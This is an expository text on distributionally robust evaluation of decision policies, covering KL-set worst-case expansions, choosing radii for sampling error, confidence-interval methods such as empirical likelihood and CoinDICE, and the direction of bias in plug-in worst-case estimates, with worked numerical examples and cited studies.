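The robustness gap of a small KL set is about $\sqrt{2\delta\,\mathrm{Var}(R)}$, and this follows from the worst model's weights, which are proportional to $e^{-R/a}$. Write $t=1/a$, so that $t=0$ leaves the nominal model alone and larger values tilt it further toward low rewards. Let $m$ be the mean reward, $\mathrm{Var}(R)$ its variance and $k=E[(R-m)^3]$ its third central moment, which is negative when the unusual outcomes are mostly bad ones. The standard expansion of the logarithm of an average of exponentials is

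$$\log E[e^{-tR}]=-mt+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(R)\,t^2-\tfrac16k\,t^3+\dots$$

The mean reward under the tilted model is minus the derivative of this expression:

$$m-\mathrm{Var}(R)\,t+\tfrac12k\,t^2+\dots$$

The tilted model's divergence from the nominal model is minus $t$ times that mean, minus the logarithm above, which comes to

$$\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(R)\,t^2-\tfrac13k\,t^3+\dots$$

So a small tilt lowers the mean in proportion to $t$ but uses up divergence in proportion to $t^2$. Setting the divergence equal to the radius $\delta$ and keeping only the leading term gives $t\approx\sqrt{2\delta/\mathrm{Var}(R)}$. Substituting this into the mean gives

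$$V_{\mathcal U}\approx E[R]-\sqrt{2\delta\,\mathrm{Var}(R)} .$$

In the example, with radius $\delta=0.1$, the approximation gives $0.8-\sqrt{0.2\times0.16}=0.621$, and the exact value is 0.605. The approximation improves quickly as the set shrinks. It gives 0.400 at $\delta=0.5$, where the exact value is 0.339, and 0.743 at $\delta=0.01$, where the exact value is 0.742.

Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, proved the expansion for any non-constant reward whose extreme values are rare enough for $E[e^{tR}]$ to be finite near $t=0$, and also derived the next term, $k\delta/(3\mathrm{Var}(R))$. For the 0.8 policy, $k$ is $-0.096$, so this term lowers the approximation by 0.02 to 0.601. The uncorrected formula is too optimistic for policies like this one that usually succeed and occasionally fail, which are often the ones people worry about. For a policy that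 succeeds only 20% of the time, $k$ has the opposite sign. The uncorrected formula gives 0.021, the corrected formula gives 0.041, and the exact value is 0.046.

Lam also treats a cost that depends on a whole sequence of independent draws from one uncertain distribution, such as the waiting time of the hundredth customer in a queue. The variance in the formula is then the variance of a sum. For each possible value of a draw, the sum adds up, over all positions in the sequence, the expected cost given that this value was drawn at that position. A value with a small effect at every position can therefore have a large total effect.

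Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, extend the link to other smooth f-divergences, centring the set on the observed frequencies with a radius that shrinks like $1/n$. They show that the worst case equals the sample mean minus a multiple of the sample standard deviation, up to an error that is negligible next to $1/\sqrt n$. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, use this result to choose decisions with low average loss and low variance. Solving the robust problem has nearly the same effect as adding a variance penalty to the loss. The robust problem stays convex when the losses are convex, whereas the penalised problem is generally not convex and so is hard to solve.

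Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, penalize the adversary in proportion to the divergence instead of limiting it to a fixed radius. For KL and a small robustness parameter $c$, the objective is about $E[R]-\tfrac c2\mathrm{Var}(R)$, which contains the variance rather than the square root of the variance found in the fixed-radius version. They prove that when the reward is a smooth, concave function of the decision, a little robustness reduces the variance of the reward on new data by almost an order of magnitude more than it changes the mean.

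In their logistic regression on breast cancer data, one setting of $c$ reduced the estimated variance by 33% and also raised the mean log-likelihood by 1.1%. In their portfolio problem, with ten assets and only 50 months of data, every level of robustness lowered the expected utility, so an analyst who tuned $c$ for the highest mean would have chosen no robustness. Yet one setting cut the variance by 42% while lowering the expected utility by 0.07%.

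These gains come from making a different decision. Evaluating a fixed policy robustly does not reduce the variance of its rewards. The 0.8 policy, for example, has a variance of 0.16 at every radius.

### Reward variance and estimator variance

The variance in the expansion measures how much the reward differs between customers or patients, while an estimator's variance measures how much its estimate would differ between samples. For the same policy and rewards, the success rate over 100 direct trials has a variance of $0.16/100=0.0016$, and the importance-weighted average over 100 rounds of the coin-toss log has a variance of $0.96/100=0.0096$.

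The distinction matters because either variance can appear under the same square root. An analyst who fears a change in the environment draws the set around the distribution of the policy's own rewards, so the relevant variance is 0.16. Using the weighted rewards by mistake would replace 0.16 with 0.96 and give $0.8-\sqrt{0.2\times0.96}=0.362$. This would penalise the policy because the log came from a coin toss, which has no bearing on how the policy would do in Europe. If the analyst fears only sampling error, the variance of the weighted rewards is the right one, because that error depends on how the log was collected.

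The two fears also call for different radii. The radius that guards against a changed environment stays fixed as the data grow, and choosing it takes information from outside the log. If sampling error is the only concern, the radius should shrink toward zero as the data grow, at a rate given by statistical theory.

### The radius that covers sampling error

Suppose the environment will not change and the only worry is that 100 trials are a small sample. The analyst centres a KL set on the observed frequencies and wants its lowest value to fall below the policy's true value in 95% of samples. Let $\bar R$ be the average observed reward and $s^2$ the sample variance. By the expansion, the lowest value in the set is about $\bar R-\sqrt{2\delta s^2}$. By the central limit theorem, $\bar R-1.645\sqrt{s^2/n}$ lies below the true value in about 95% of large samples. The two expressions agree when

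$$2\delta=\frac{1.645^2}{n},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta=\frac{2.706}{2n}\approx\frac{1.353}{n}.$$

The variance cancels, so the analyst can fix the radius before seeing any data. With 80 successes in 100 trials, the radius is about 0.0135 and the bound about 0.734. Solving the KL problem exactly instead of using the expansion gives 0.732. With 10,000 trials, the radius is 0.000135 and the bound is 0.793.

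Duchi and colleagues write this radius as $\rho/n$, where $\rho$ is 2.706, the 90% point of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. They use the 90% point because a one-sided bound puts all of its 5% error on one side. A two-sided 95% interval uses 3.841. Their formula has no 2 in the denominator because they scale every divergence so that the second derivative of $f$ at 1 equals 2. The chi-squared divergence $E[(w-1)^2]$ already has this scale, so its radius is 0.027 at $n=100$. The usual KL divergence has second derivative 1, so its radius is half as large. Using 0.027 for KL by mistake gives a bound of 0.707 instead of 0.734, and coverage of about 99% instead of 95%.

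The lower bound can have the right coverage in large samples even if the set does not contain the true model. This happens when rewards can take any value in an interval and the set only reweights the observed rewards, so it can never contain the true distribution. The radius only has to be large enough to cover the mean, a single number. Covering the whole distribution takes a larger radius. With ten possible outcomes, a KL region that contains the true probabilities in 95% of large samples needs a radius of about 0.085 at $n=100$, six times the radius needed for the mean. For a reward with a variance of 0.16 and a sample mean of 0.8, the expansion with this larger radius gives a lower bound of 0.64.

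The guarantee also assumes independent observations with a finite variance. In a Markov chain, each observation depends on the one before. Duchi and colleagues show that coverage then depends on the ratio of the ordinary variance to the long-run variance, which includes the correlation between observations at different times. If this correlation doubles the variance of the average, a nominal 95% lower bound holds in only about 88% of large samples. They propose splitting the sequence into blocks and correcting the bound using the differences between blocks.

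The bound can also fail in small samples. Suppose all 100 trials succeed. Every reweighting of the observations has an average of 1, so the lower bound is 1 at any radius. Yet a policy with a true success rate of 0.99 produces such a sample 37% of the time. Swapping the two models in the KL divergence helps because it lets the candidate models include outcomes that were not observed. If failure is possible, the same radius of 0.0135 gives a lower bound of $e^{-0.0135}\approx0.987$, which is still above the exact binomial bound of 0.970.

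### How well such bounds cover in experiments

The swapped divergence is the basis of empirical likelihood, which Art Owen introduced in 1988. The method ranks candidate distributions by how probable they make the observed sample, without assuming a particular shape. *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits* (Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro, 2019) uses this method to build confidence intervals for a policy's value from a log. Each candidate is a joint distribution of importance weights and rewards. It must make the log sufficiently probable, and its average importance weight must equal one, as it does for any correctly recorded log. The lowest policy value among these candidates is the lower end of the interval.

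In the coin-toss log, the condition on the average weight raises the lower bound considerably. Without it, the adversary could lower the estimate by supposing that A came up less often than it did, and with 100 rounds and a weighted average of 0.8, the large-sample 95% lower bound would be about 0.64. With the condition, the adversary has to lower the success rate among the rounds with A, so the relevant variance falls from 0.96 to 0.32 and the bound rises to about 0.71. Direct trials would have given 0.73. The method also allows a candidate to put some probability on one extreme outcome absent from the log, with reward 0, so the lower bound stays below 1 even if every recorded reward is 1.

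Karampatziakis and colleagues tested the empirical-likelihood intervals on 40 classification datasets that they had turned into logged decision problems, with 60 resampled logs for each. Of the 2,400 nominal 95% intervals, 97.5% contained the true value. Coverage was 91.2% for the usual normal approximation and 99.6% for a conservative binomial method, whose intervals were almost three times as wide. The normal intervals were only about 1% narrower than the empirical-likelihood intervals at the median, so width alone does not explain their poor coverage. In simulations, the width of the empirical-likelihood intervals varied less from sample to sample. Their coverage guarantee holds only in large samples, so the evidence for good coverage in small ones is experimental. *Bayesian Inference of Contextual Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) develops a Bayesian version of the approach.

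*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) builds intervals for the value of a policy that acts over many steps. The data are recorded transitions, each with a state, action, reward and next state, and the analyst need not know which policies produced them. The adversary may reweight the transitions within an f-divergence of $\xi/n$. For each reweighting, the method works out how often the evaluated policy would take each action in each state, then uses these frequencies to compute the policy's value. The interval runs from the lowest value to the highest. Using these frequencies avoids multiplying importance weights along a trajectory, which would make the variance explode over long horizons.

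They prove that the coverage approaches the chosen level if the transitions are independent, the optimisation problem has a unique solution and the chosen features can represent the policy's long-run value. They also prove a bound for finite samples, but found it conservative and used the large-sample version in their experiments. In a two-armed problem, the evaluated policy chose the better arm 95% of the time and the logging policy 55% of the time. Over 200 repetitions, the coverage was close to the intended level, and the intervals were narrower than those from a t-test or the bootstrap, which did worse when data were scarce. The advantage in coverage was larger in two simulated environments with many steps. However, with 200 repetitions, a measured coverage near 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so small differences could be due to chance.

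The coverage fell short in Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous movements. Dai and colleagues suspect that their algorithm did not fully solve the optimisation problem. This test was also weaker than the others because they compared the intervals with the median of many estimates rather than with the policy's actual value. The estimates came from neural networks for their own method and from importance sampling for the competing methods, so an error common to all the estimates of one kind would not have shown up.

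Wang, Gao and Zha (2020), in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, object to the assumption of independent transitions. A log often contains only one or a few trajectories, and successive records depend on each other. But each time a given state occurs, the action and next state are drawn afresh from the same probabilities. Wang, Gao and Zha therefore build a separate Wasserstein set for each state from the $n_s$ records that start there, with a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_s}$. This is consistent with the $1/n$ radius for KL, because the loss grows in proportion to a Wasserstein radius but with the square root of a KL radius. In both cases the bound approaches the true value at the rate $1/\sqrt n$.

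They prove that the resulting interval, widened by a term of order $1/n_s$, covers the true value with a stated probability at any sample size. Such guarantees require a much larger radius than large-sample bounds do. For a state with 100 records, where distances and values are at most 1, keeping that state's contribution to the error probability near 5% takes a radius of about 0.42, whereas a Wasserstein radius of 0.066 would be enough for the large-sample bound of 0.734 in the one-step success example. Using a separate set for each state also widens the interval, because the worst case can combine errors that hurt the policy in every state at once, whereas real sampling errors partly cancel. Wang and colleagues estimate that this widens the interval by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of states. They accept this because dropping the separation generally makes the worst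 case intractable.

Gotoh and colleagues criticise setting the radius by a conventional confidence level such as 90%, 95% or 99%. Those levels do not depend on the data or the objective, and in the portfolio problem they led to very conservative decisions. The criticism applies when the radius is a tuning parameter for choosing a decision, which is then judged by its performance. When the task is to report a lower bound for a fixed policy, the confidence level sets how often the bound may fail.

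### Covering both risks

A set that covers only sampling error doesn't account for a new environment, and the plug-in worst case for a new environment still contains sampling error. With 100 direct trials and a KL radius of 0.1, the plug-in estimate of 0.605 has a standard deviation of about 0.051. For a bound to lie below the worst-case value in 95% of samples, the analyst has to subtract a further $1.645\times0.051\approx0.084$, which leaves 0.52. This calculation ignores the estimation bias, whose sign needs a separate argument. The bound is 0.73 if it covers sampling error alone and 0.52 if it also covers a new environment.

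*Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* works this out for logged data, with one transport set for the mix of situations and another for the rewards. For each combination of situation and action, the method first estimates the worst-case reward from the $m$ matching records. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it then subtracts the penalty

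$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2m}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2N/\alpha)}{2m}},$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14…, $N$ is the number of combinations and $\alpha$ is the permitted error probability. Next it computes the worst mix of situations using these reduced rewards. Finally, it subtracts a second penalty for not knowing the original mix exactly, which also shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The result lies below the worst-case value with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

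The earlier policy succeeds with 90% of younger and 50% of older customers, so its nominal value is 0.70 in a population with equal numbers of each. If the reward set allows each success rate to fall by 0.05, and the other set allows a tenth of all customers to change from younger to older, the worst-case value is $0.4\times0.85+0.6\times0.45=0.61$. In this example there are two possible actions, and the log contains 100 records for each of the four combinations of action and age group, with frequencies that happen to match the true ones. At $\alpha=0.05$, the penalty is 0.285 on each reward and 0.093 on the mix, so the reported bound is 0.23. With a hundred times as many records, both penalties are a tenth as large and the bound is 0.57. The allowance for a changed environment, which is the difference between 0.70 and 0.61, is 0.09 in both cases.

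At 400 records, most of the gap between 0.70 and 0.23 comes from the cautious treatment of sampling error. The penalty is large partly because it holds at any sample size and for all policies at once. It still improves on Shen and colleagues' analysis of their Wasserstein method, which the paper shows would give a penalty of 0.65 per reward in this example. Their penalty also grows with the number of values a reward can take, so it does not cover continuous rewards.

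### An argument for putting bias before variance

Mean squared error weights squared bias and variance equally. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, argue that bias deserves much more weight when the estimate feeds into a decision and the decision maker cares about the worst case. They consider the risk of a decision rule, meaning its expected loss over repeated samples, and take the worst case over the policy's unknown effect, not over a set of changed environments.

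In the simplest version, a policy maker sets one instrument $a$, such as an interest rate, to move one outcome by a target amount of 1. The outcome moves by $\theta a$, and the loss is $(1-\theta a)^2$. The policy maker doesn't know the effect $\theta$ but has an estimate $X$, which is normally distributed around $\theta$ with known variance $\sigma^2$. Doing nothing always gives a loss of 1. The plug-in rule $a=1/X$ would be optimal if the estimate were exact, but its expected loss is infinite for every nonzero $\theta$ because the action is enormous whenever $X$ falls near zero. A cautious rule, $a=X/(X^2+\sigma^2)$, shrinks the action when the estimate is small relative to the noise, and its expected loss never exceeds 1. If $\sigma=1$ and $X=0.1$, the plug-in action is 10 and the cautious action is about 0.1.

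If every value of $\theta$ is possible, the amount of noise does not affect this worst case. When $\theta$ and $\sigma$ both double, the action halves and the effect doubles, so the risk of each rule is unchanged. More noise only changes which $\theta$ is worst.

A possible bias does affect it. Suppose the estimate has mean $\theta+b$, where the policy maker knows only that $b$ lies between $-K$ and $K$. Take a small effect $h\le K$ and compare two cases. In one, the effect is $h$ and the bias is $-h$. In the other, the effect is $-h$ and the bias is $h$. The estimate is centred on zero both times, so the data cannot tell the cases apart, and any rule takes the same actions in both. The average of the two losses is

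$$\tfrac12(1-ha)^2+\tfrac12(1+ha)^2=1+h^2a^2 .$$

This exceeds 1 whenever the policy maker acts, so doing nothing is the only rule with a worst-case risk of 1, however small $K$ is. Montiel Olea and colleagues do not recommend doing nothing, because it forgoes large gains when the effect is strong and well estimated. With several targets, doing nothing is the only rule with the lowest worst-case risk even without bias, but the cautious rule comes close. For one instrument and normal noise, they calculate that the cautious rule's worst-case risk is at most 10.4% higher. But this risk rises in proportion to the possible bias when that bias is small, so they advise policy makers to prefer an unbiased but noisy estimate to a precise one with a moderate bias. In macroeconomics this favours local projections, which estimate the effect at each horizon directly, over vector autoregressions with few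 lags, which are more precise but can be biased if the model is slightly wrong.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions that the effect is linear, the loss is quadratic, and the policy maker cannot rule out effects close to zero or of either sign. For any particular effect, a less noisy estimate still leads to better decisions. Someone who knew that $\theta$ lay between 1 and 2 would have good reason to care about variance, since a larger effect could no longer offset more noise.

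The policy maker also does not know the size or sign of the bias in this argument. If $b$ were known, subtracting it from $X$ would restore the unbiased case. The robustness gap is closer to a known bias, because an analyst can estimate it from the same data and report the nominal and worst-case values side by side. An unknown bias in the estimate of the worst-case value is more troublesome, especially if it is upward, because the reported guarantee may then be higher than the true worst-case value.

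## In which direction do ordinary estimates of the worst case err?

The direction of the error depends on how the analyst builds the candidate set. If the set is a ball of fixed radius around a nominal model estimated from data, the plug-in estimate of the worst-case value is too high on average. If the set is a fixed list of models and the analyst estimates the value under each one separately, the lowest of those estimates is too low on average. A search that misses the worst model adds an upward error. An estimate that is too low leads the analyst to pass up some opportunities, but one that is too high overstates the value the policy is guaranteed to achieve.

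### A ball around an estimated model

Take the policy that succeeds with probability 0.8, whose worst-case value over a KL set of radius 0.1 is 0.605, and suppose the analyst has seen only two trials. With probability 0.64 both succeed. No reweighting of two successes can produce a failure, so the plug-in estimate is 1. With probability 0.32 there is one success and one failure, and the KL set around a success rate of 0.5 reaches down to 0.280. With probability 0.04 both trials fail and the estimate is 0. The average estimate is

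$$0.64\times1+0.32\times0.280+0.04\times0\approx0.730,$$

which is 0.125 too high. The observed success rate itself is right on average, so the error comes from the step that turns a success rate into a worst case.

That step is a convex function of the nominal model, so the worst-case value at a mixture of two nominal models is never higher than the same mixture of their worst-case values. For example, the worst-case values at 0.6 and 1 are 0.378 and 1, which average 0.689, while the worst-case value at their midpoint, 0.8, is 0.605.

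To prove this in general, take two nominal models $P_1$ and $P_2$, and let $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ be the worst models in the balls of radius $\delta$ around them. Mix both pairs in the same proportions:

$$P=tP_1+(1-t)P_2,\qquad Q=tQ_1+(1-t)Q_2 .$$

The value of the policy under $Q$ is $t$ times its value under $Q_1$ plus $1-t$ times its value under $Q_2$. If $Q$ lies in the ball around $P$, the worst-case value at $P$ can't be higher than that, which is the convexity we want. So it only remains to show that $Q$ is close enough to $P$. An f-divergence adds up $p\,f(q/p)$ over the outcomes, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the two models give an outcome. For the mixtures, the ratio $q/p$ is a weighted average of $q_1/p_1$ and $q_2/p_2$, with weights $tp_1/p$ and $(1-t)p_2/p$. Since $f$ is convex,

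$$p\,f\!\left(\frac qp\right)\le t\,p_1f\!\left(\frac{q_1}{p_1}\right)+(1-t)\,p_2f\!\left(\frac{q_2}{p_2}\right).$$

Summing over outcomes shows that the divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is at most $t\delta+(1-t)\delta=\delta$.

Jensen's inequality does the rest. It says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The empirical distribution $\hat P$ averages to the true nominal model $P$ over repeated samples, so writing $V(P)$ for the worst-case value over the ball around $P$,

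$$E[V(\hat P)]\ge V(E[\hat P])=V(P).$$

The proof covers KL, chi-squared and total variation. It also works for density-ratio bounds, because mixing models preserves the bounds on the ratio, and for Wasserstein sets, because two transport plans can be mixed in the same way as the models.

Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, reach the same conclusion from the formula with multipliers. For any fixed pair of multipliers, the formula is an ordinary average over the data, so its sample version is unbiased. The worst-case value is the maximum over all pairs. The analyst finds this maximum on the sample, and the highest of many noisy numbers is on average at least as high as the highest of their means. After two successes, for instance, the sample maximum is at a penalty of zero, because nothing in the sample lets the adversary lower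 the reward.

With a single observation the robustness gap disappears altogether. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, show this for a family of divergences that includes chi-squared, with KL as a limiting case. For one observed reward $X$, the plug-in formula becomes

$$\max_{\eta}\;\bigl\{\eta-c\max(\eta-X,0)\bigr\},$$

where $c$ exceeds 1 whenever the radius is positive. The expression rises one for one until $\eta$ reaches $X$ and falls after that, so the maximum is $X$ itself, whatever the radius. In the example, the average estimate from one trial is therefore 0.8, the nominal value. This is awkward for Q-learning, a standard method that updates its estimates of long-run value after every single observed step. The method relies on one observation giving an unbiased update, and here it gives the ordinary update with no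 robustness in it.

### How quickly the error shrinks

With ten trials the plug-in estimate averages 0.629, and with a hundred it is about 0.0014 too high. For a success probability $p$ and a small KL radius, the curvature of the worst-case value gives the approximation

$$\text{bias}\approx\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}}{8n\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

once the sample is large enough to contain many successes and many failures. At a hundred trials the estimate also has a standard deviation of about 0.051, so chance matters far more than bias. The lower bound of 0.52 calculated earlier for this case left out the bias, but including it would hardly change the figure.

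The bias matters more when someone averages many estimates from small samples. Suppose an analyst splits 10,000 trials into 1,000 batches of ten and averages the plug-in estimates. The standard deviation of the average is only about 0.006, but its mean is still 0.629, not 0.605. A single plug-in estimate from all 10,000 trials would have almost no bias.

With a chi-squared penalty, the excess arises because the plug-in estimate understates the variance. The adversary minimises the expected reward plus $\lambda$ times the divergence, as in the penalty of Gotoh and colleagues. If the chi-squared divergence includes a factor of one half, as Levy and colleagues define it, the penalised worst case is $E[R]-\mathrm{Var}(R)/(2\lambda)$ when $\lambda$ is at least as large as the range of the reward. The plug-in estimate replaces the variance with the average squared distance from the sample mean.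 On average this is $1-1/n$ times the true variance, because the sample mean lies closer to the observations than the true mean does. The estimate is therefore too high by exactly $\mathrm{Var}(R)/(2\lambda n)$ on average. With $\lambda=1$ the true value in the example is 0.72, and ten trials give 0.728 on average.

Levy and colleagues bound the bias for several kinds of set. They prove that the plug-in estimate of the largest expected loss is too low. If the reward is one minus the loss, the estimate of the lowest expected reward is too high by the same amount. For rewards between 0 and 1, where $\delta$ is the chi-squared radius without the factor of one half, their bounds are as follows.

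| Set or penalty | Most by which the plug-in estimate is too high on average, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ | $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ |
| Chi-squared set of radius $\delta$ | $\sqrt{(1+\delta/2)\log n/n}$ |
| Chi-squared penalty $\lambda$ | $1/(\lambda n)$ |
| Any of these, if the reward's quantiles change smoothly | $G/n$ |

The last row applies when raising the quantile level by a small amount raises the reward by at most $G$ times that amount. This excludes success-or-failure rewards, because they jump from one value to the other. For those rewards, Levy and colleagues show that the first three bounds are within a constant or logarithmic factor of the best possible without further assumptions.

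The slow rate for CVaR comes from a kink. At level 0.2, the CVaR of the 0.8 policy is the average of its worst fifth of outcomes, which are all failures, so the true value is 0. In a sample of 100 with only 15 failures, the worst fifth includes five successes and the estimate is 0.25. In a sample with 25 failures, the estimate is 0, since it can't go below the lowest reward. No low errors offset the high ones, so the estimate is about 0.08 too high on average. A hundred times as much data only reduces this bias to 0.008. At level 0.3, the true CVaR is 0.333, few samples of 100 come near the kink, and the bias is below 0.001.

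This kink can also arise with the density-ratio sets that guard against hidden factors. With $L=4$, the relevant share of outcomes is $1/(L+1)=0.2$. The 0.8 policy then has a worst-case value of 0.20, but the plug-in estimate from 100 trials averages 0.26.

The plug-in estimate does better when the reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1, even if the adversary may choose any distribution on that interval. The true worst-case value is then 0, and the estimate is the lowest reward in the sample, which averages $1/(n+1)$, or about 0.01 with 100 observations. The $G/n$ bound doesn't depend on the size of the set, and this example is its extreme case.

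Levy and colleagues trained image classifiers on handwritten and typed digits and on ImageNet photographs, and found that the bias was negligible with batches as small as ten. But they judged the bias by how well the training worked. A bias that affects all the classifiers about equally does little harm to training, whereas it shifts a reported guarantee by its full amount.

### Rare outcomes

The number of observations is a poor guide to the bias when the outcome that matters is rare. With a KL radius of 0.1, a policy that succeeds 99% of the time has a worst-case value of 0.920. With 100 trials, the plug-in estimate is 1 in the 37% of samples without a failure, and it averages 0.939 over all samples. That average is too high by about 0.020, which is more than a quarter of the robustness gap, the 0.07 difference between the policy's success rate and its worst-case value. The bias is 14 times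 that of the 0.8 policy at the same radius and number of trials, even though the 99% policy's rewards vary much less.

With 100 trials the analyst expects 20 failures from the first policy but only one from the second, and if the sample contains no failures, every model in the KL set gives failure zero probability. Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Distributionally Robust Q-Learning*, summarise this difficulty in one number, $p_{\min}$, the smallest positive probability that the nominal model gives to any reward or next state. They argue that an accurate estimate needs at least $1/p_{\min}$ observations in the worst case, because the analyst has to know every outcome that can occur. Even that many is barely enough, since the second policy's 100 trials, for example, could easily include no failures.

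For KL sets, they prove that the size of the bias in either direction is at most a constant times $1/(p_{\min}^3n)$, apart from a logarithmic factor. The proof requires the radius to be below $p_{\min}/24$, which keeps the adversary from moving all the probability to a single outcome. The 0.8 example uses a radius of 0.1, far above its limit of about 0.008.

The bound is useful for showing how the bias depends on $n$, but its constant of 4,480 makes it too loose to use in a calculation. For the 0.8 policy, the bound is roughly $950{,}000/n$, while the approximation above puts the actual bias near $0.03/n$ at a radius of 0.005. The cube of $p_{\min}$ may not reflect the real difficulty either. An earlier bound that Wang and colleagues cite for a different algorithm has only the first power of $p_{\min}$, although it grows without limit as the radius shrinks. For chi-squared sets, their own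 bound on the number of observations needed to learn a policy grows as $1/p_{\min}^2$ instead of $1/p_{\min}^3$. When $p_{\min}$ falls from 0.2 to 0.01, the chi-squared bound rises by a factor of 400 and the KL bound by a factor of 8,000.

Wang and colleagues need the bias to be of order $1/n$ because their algorithm draws a fresh batch of $n$ observations in each of $k$ rounds. In their error bound for the simpler of their two algorithms, the noise term shrinks like $1/\sqrt{nk}$, so more rounds reduce it. The bias term shrinks only like $1/n$, so more rounds don't reduce it, as in the example of the 1,000 small batches.

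### A fixed list of models

Now suppose the candidates are fixed in advance, like the three customer populations, and the analyst runs a separate trial in each. Let $\hat V_j$ be an unbiased estimate of the value $V_j$ under model $j$. The lowest estimate never exceeds any particular $\hat V_j$, so its average never exceeds any particular $V_j$. It follows that

$$E\bigl[\min_j\hat V_j\bigr]\le\min_jV_j .$$

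The lowest estimate tends to come from a model where the policy's true value is low, where sampling error has pushed the estimate down, or both, and the analyst can't tell which.

The error is largest when the candidates are equally good. The lower of two numbers is their average minus half the distance between them. If both estimates have independent normal errors with standard error $\sigma$, half the distance averages $\sigma/\sqrt\pi$. With $\sigma=0.05$, the minimum is too low by about 0.028 for two equally good candidates, 0.077 for ten, and 0.125 for a hundred. An analyst who adds candidates out of caution therefore lowers the estimate even if none of them is worse than the existing ones.

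If one candidate is clearly the worst, the bias nearly vanishes. The three populations have values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and with the same standard error the minimum estimate is too low by only about 0.003. Computing all the estimates from the same patients also reduces the bias, because an unlucky sample lowers them together and creates fewer false differences between them. For two equally good candidates, a correlation of 0.75 between the errors halves the bias to 0.014.

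Both procedures take a minimum over uncertain quantities, but they err in opposite directions because only the ball changes with the sample. Around the true nominal model of the 0.8 policy, the worst model gives failures weight 1.98 and successes weight 0.76. If the sample consists of two successes, that reweighting is no longer allowed, because each success must keep a weight of 1. An unrepresentative sample can therefore exclude the model that the adversary would have chosen.

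Some sets combine the two constructions. Suppose the policy with 99% success runs in two identical hospitals, and the analyst draws a KL ball of radius 0.1 around the results of 100 patients in each. The true worst-case value is 0.920. Each hospital's estimate averages 0.939, which is too high, while the lower of the two averages 0.913, which is slightly too low. The two errors nearly cancel only because of these particular numbers. With the 0.8 policy, the lower estimate would be about 0.027 too low.

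### Minima over learned value functions

Offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed log, often takes a minimum of this kind on purpose. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) starts from SAC-N, which trains $N$ neural networks on the same log, each predicting the long-run value of every action, and uses the lowest prediction. The candidates here are learned value functions, not models of the world. They are also biased, because networks can overestimate the value of actions that rarely occur in the log, and a policy trained to seek high values will then favour those actions. The downward error of the minimum is meant to offset this overestimation.

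The size of this offset depends on $N$, the number of networks. If their errors are independent and normal, the minimum lies on average 0.56 standard errors below the mean for two networks and 1.54 for ten. Changing $N$ therefore changes how pessimistic the estimate is as well as its quality. Real networks share their data, so their errors are correlated and the drop is smaller, by an amount nobody knows in advance.

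SAC-N also takes the minimum separately for each action. Suppose one network predicts 0.9 for action A and 0.5 for action B, a second predicts the reverse, and the policy chooses each action half the time. The policy's value is 0.7 under either network. Taking the lower prediction for each action gives 0.5, which is lower than the value under either network. Chenreddy and Delage show that SAC-N amounts to using a box that contains every combination of the networks' predictions. They compare it with tighter sets, including the convex hull, which gives 0.7 in this example, and an ellipsoid fitted to cover 90% of the predictions.

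The tighter sets helped most when data were scarce. In RiverSwim, a small test problem in which most logged behaviour earns little and the best possible policy scores 100, the policy learned from the smallest logs scored 47 with the box and 60 with the 90% ellipsoid. An ellipsoid that covered all the predictions scored 55, and Chenreddy and Delage suggest that dropping the outliers avoids excessive pessimism. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task in which 100 is the score of a reference policy and can be exceeded, the box scored 69 and the 90% ellipsoid 97 with 1,000 logged steps. The differences were smaller with the largest logs, where the box and the 90% ellipsoid scored 99 and 100 in RiverSwim and 98 and 104 in LunarLander.

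One would expect this pattern if the minimum over networks is too low and the error shrinks with more data. But the scores measure how well the learned policies performed, not the error in any estimate. A tighter set could also help for other reasons. For instance, Chenreddy and Delage found that training with the box produced policies that settled too early on a single action.

### An incomplete search for the worst model

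Even with a perfectly known nominal model and no sampling error, an incomplete search for the worst candidate can overestimate the worst-case value. It can't underestimate it, because every candidate's value is at least as high as the worst-case value. For example, an analyst who checks the customer populations with values 0.8 and 0.7 but misses the third, with value 0.6, will report 0.7. An incomplete search over the multiplier in the KL formula can only err downward, so the worst-case value lies between the results of the two searches.

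Complicated simulators may have no such formula, and then the only option is to train an adversary. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this for treatment of advanced prostate cancer in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*. One policy they evaluate, AT50, comes from a pilot clinical trial. It pauses the drug abiraterone when a blood marker falls below half its initial level and resumes it when the marker returns to its initial level. A policy's value is the average number of months, up to 65, before the simulated disease progresses.

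The candidate set contains mixtures of 32 versions of the disease model, which differ in how fast the tumour cells grow and how strongly they compete. Each month, with probability $\rho$, the adversary picks the version; otherwise the simulator draws one at random. To evaluate a policy, Xie and colleagues hold it fixed and train a new neural network for 2,000 updates to choose the versions that shorten the time to progression. They acknowledge that the result is an upper estimate of the exact worst-case value.

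In one reported result, the estimated worst-case value for AT50 rises from 19.04 months at $\rho=0$ to 19.13 months at $\rho=0.1$. An exact worst-case value can't rise here, because the larger set contains the smaller one and an adversary could always choose versions at random. An incomplete search or simulation noise could explain the small increase.

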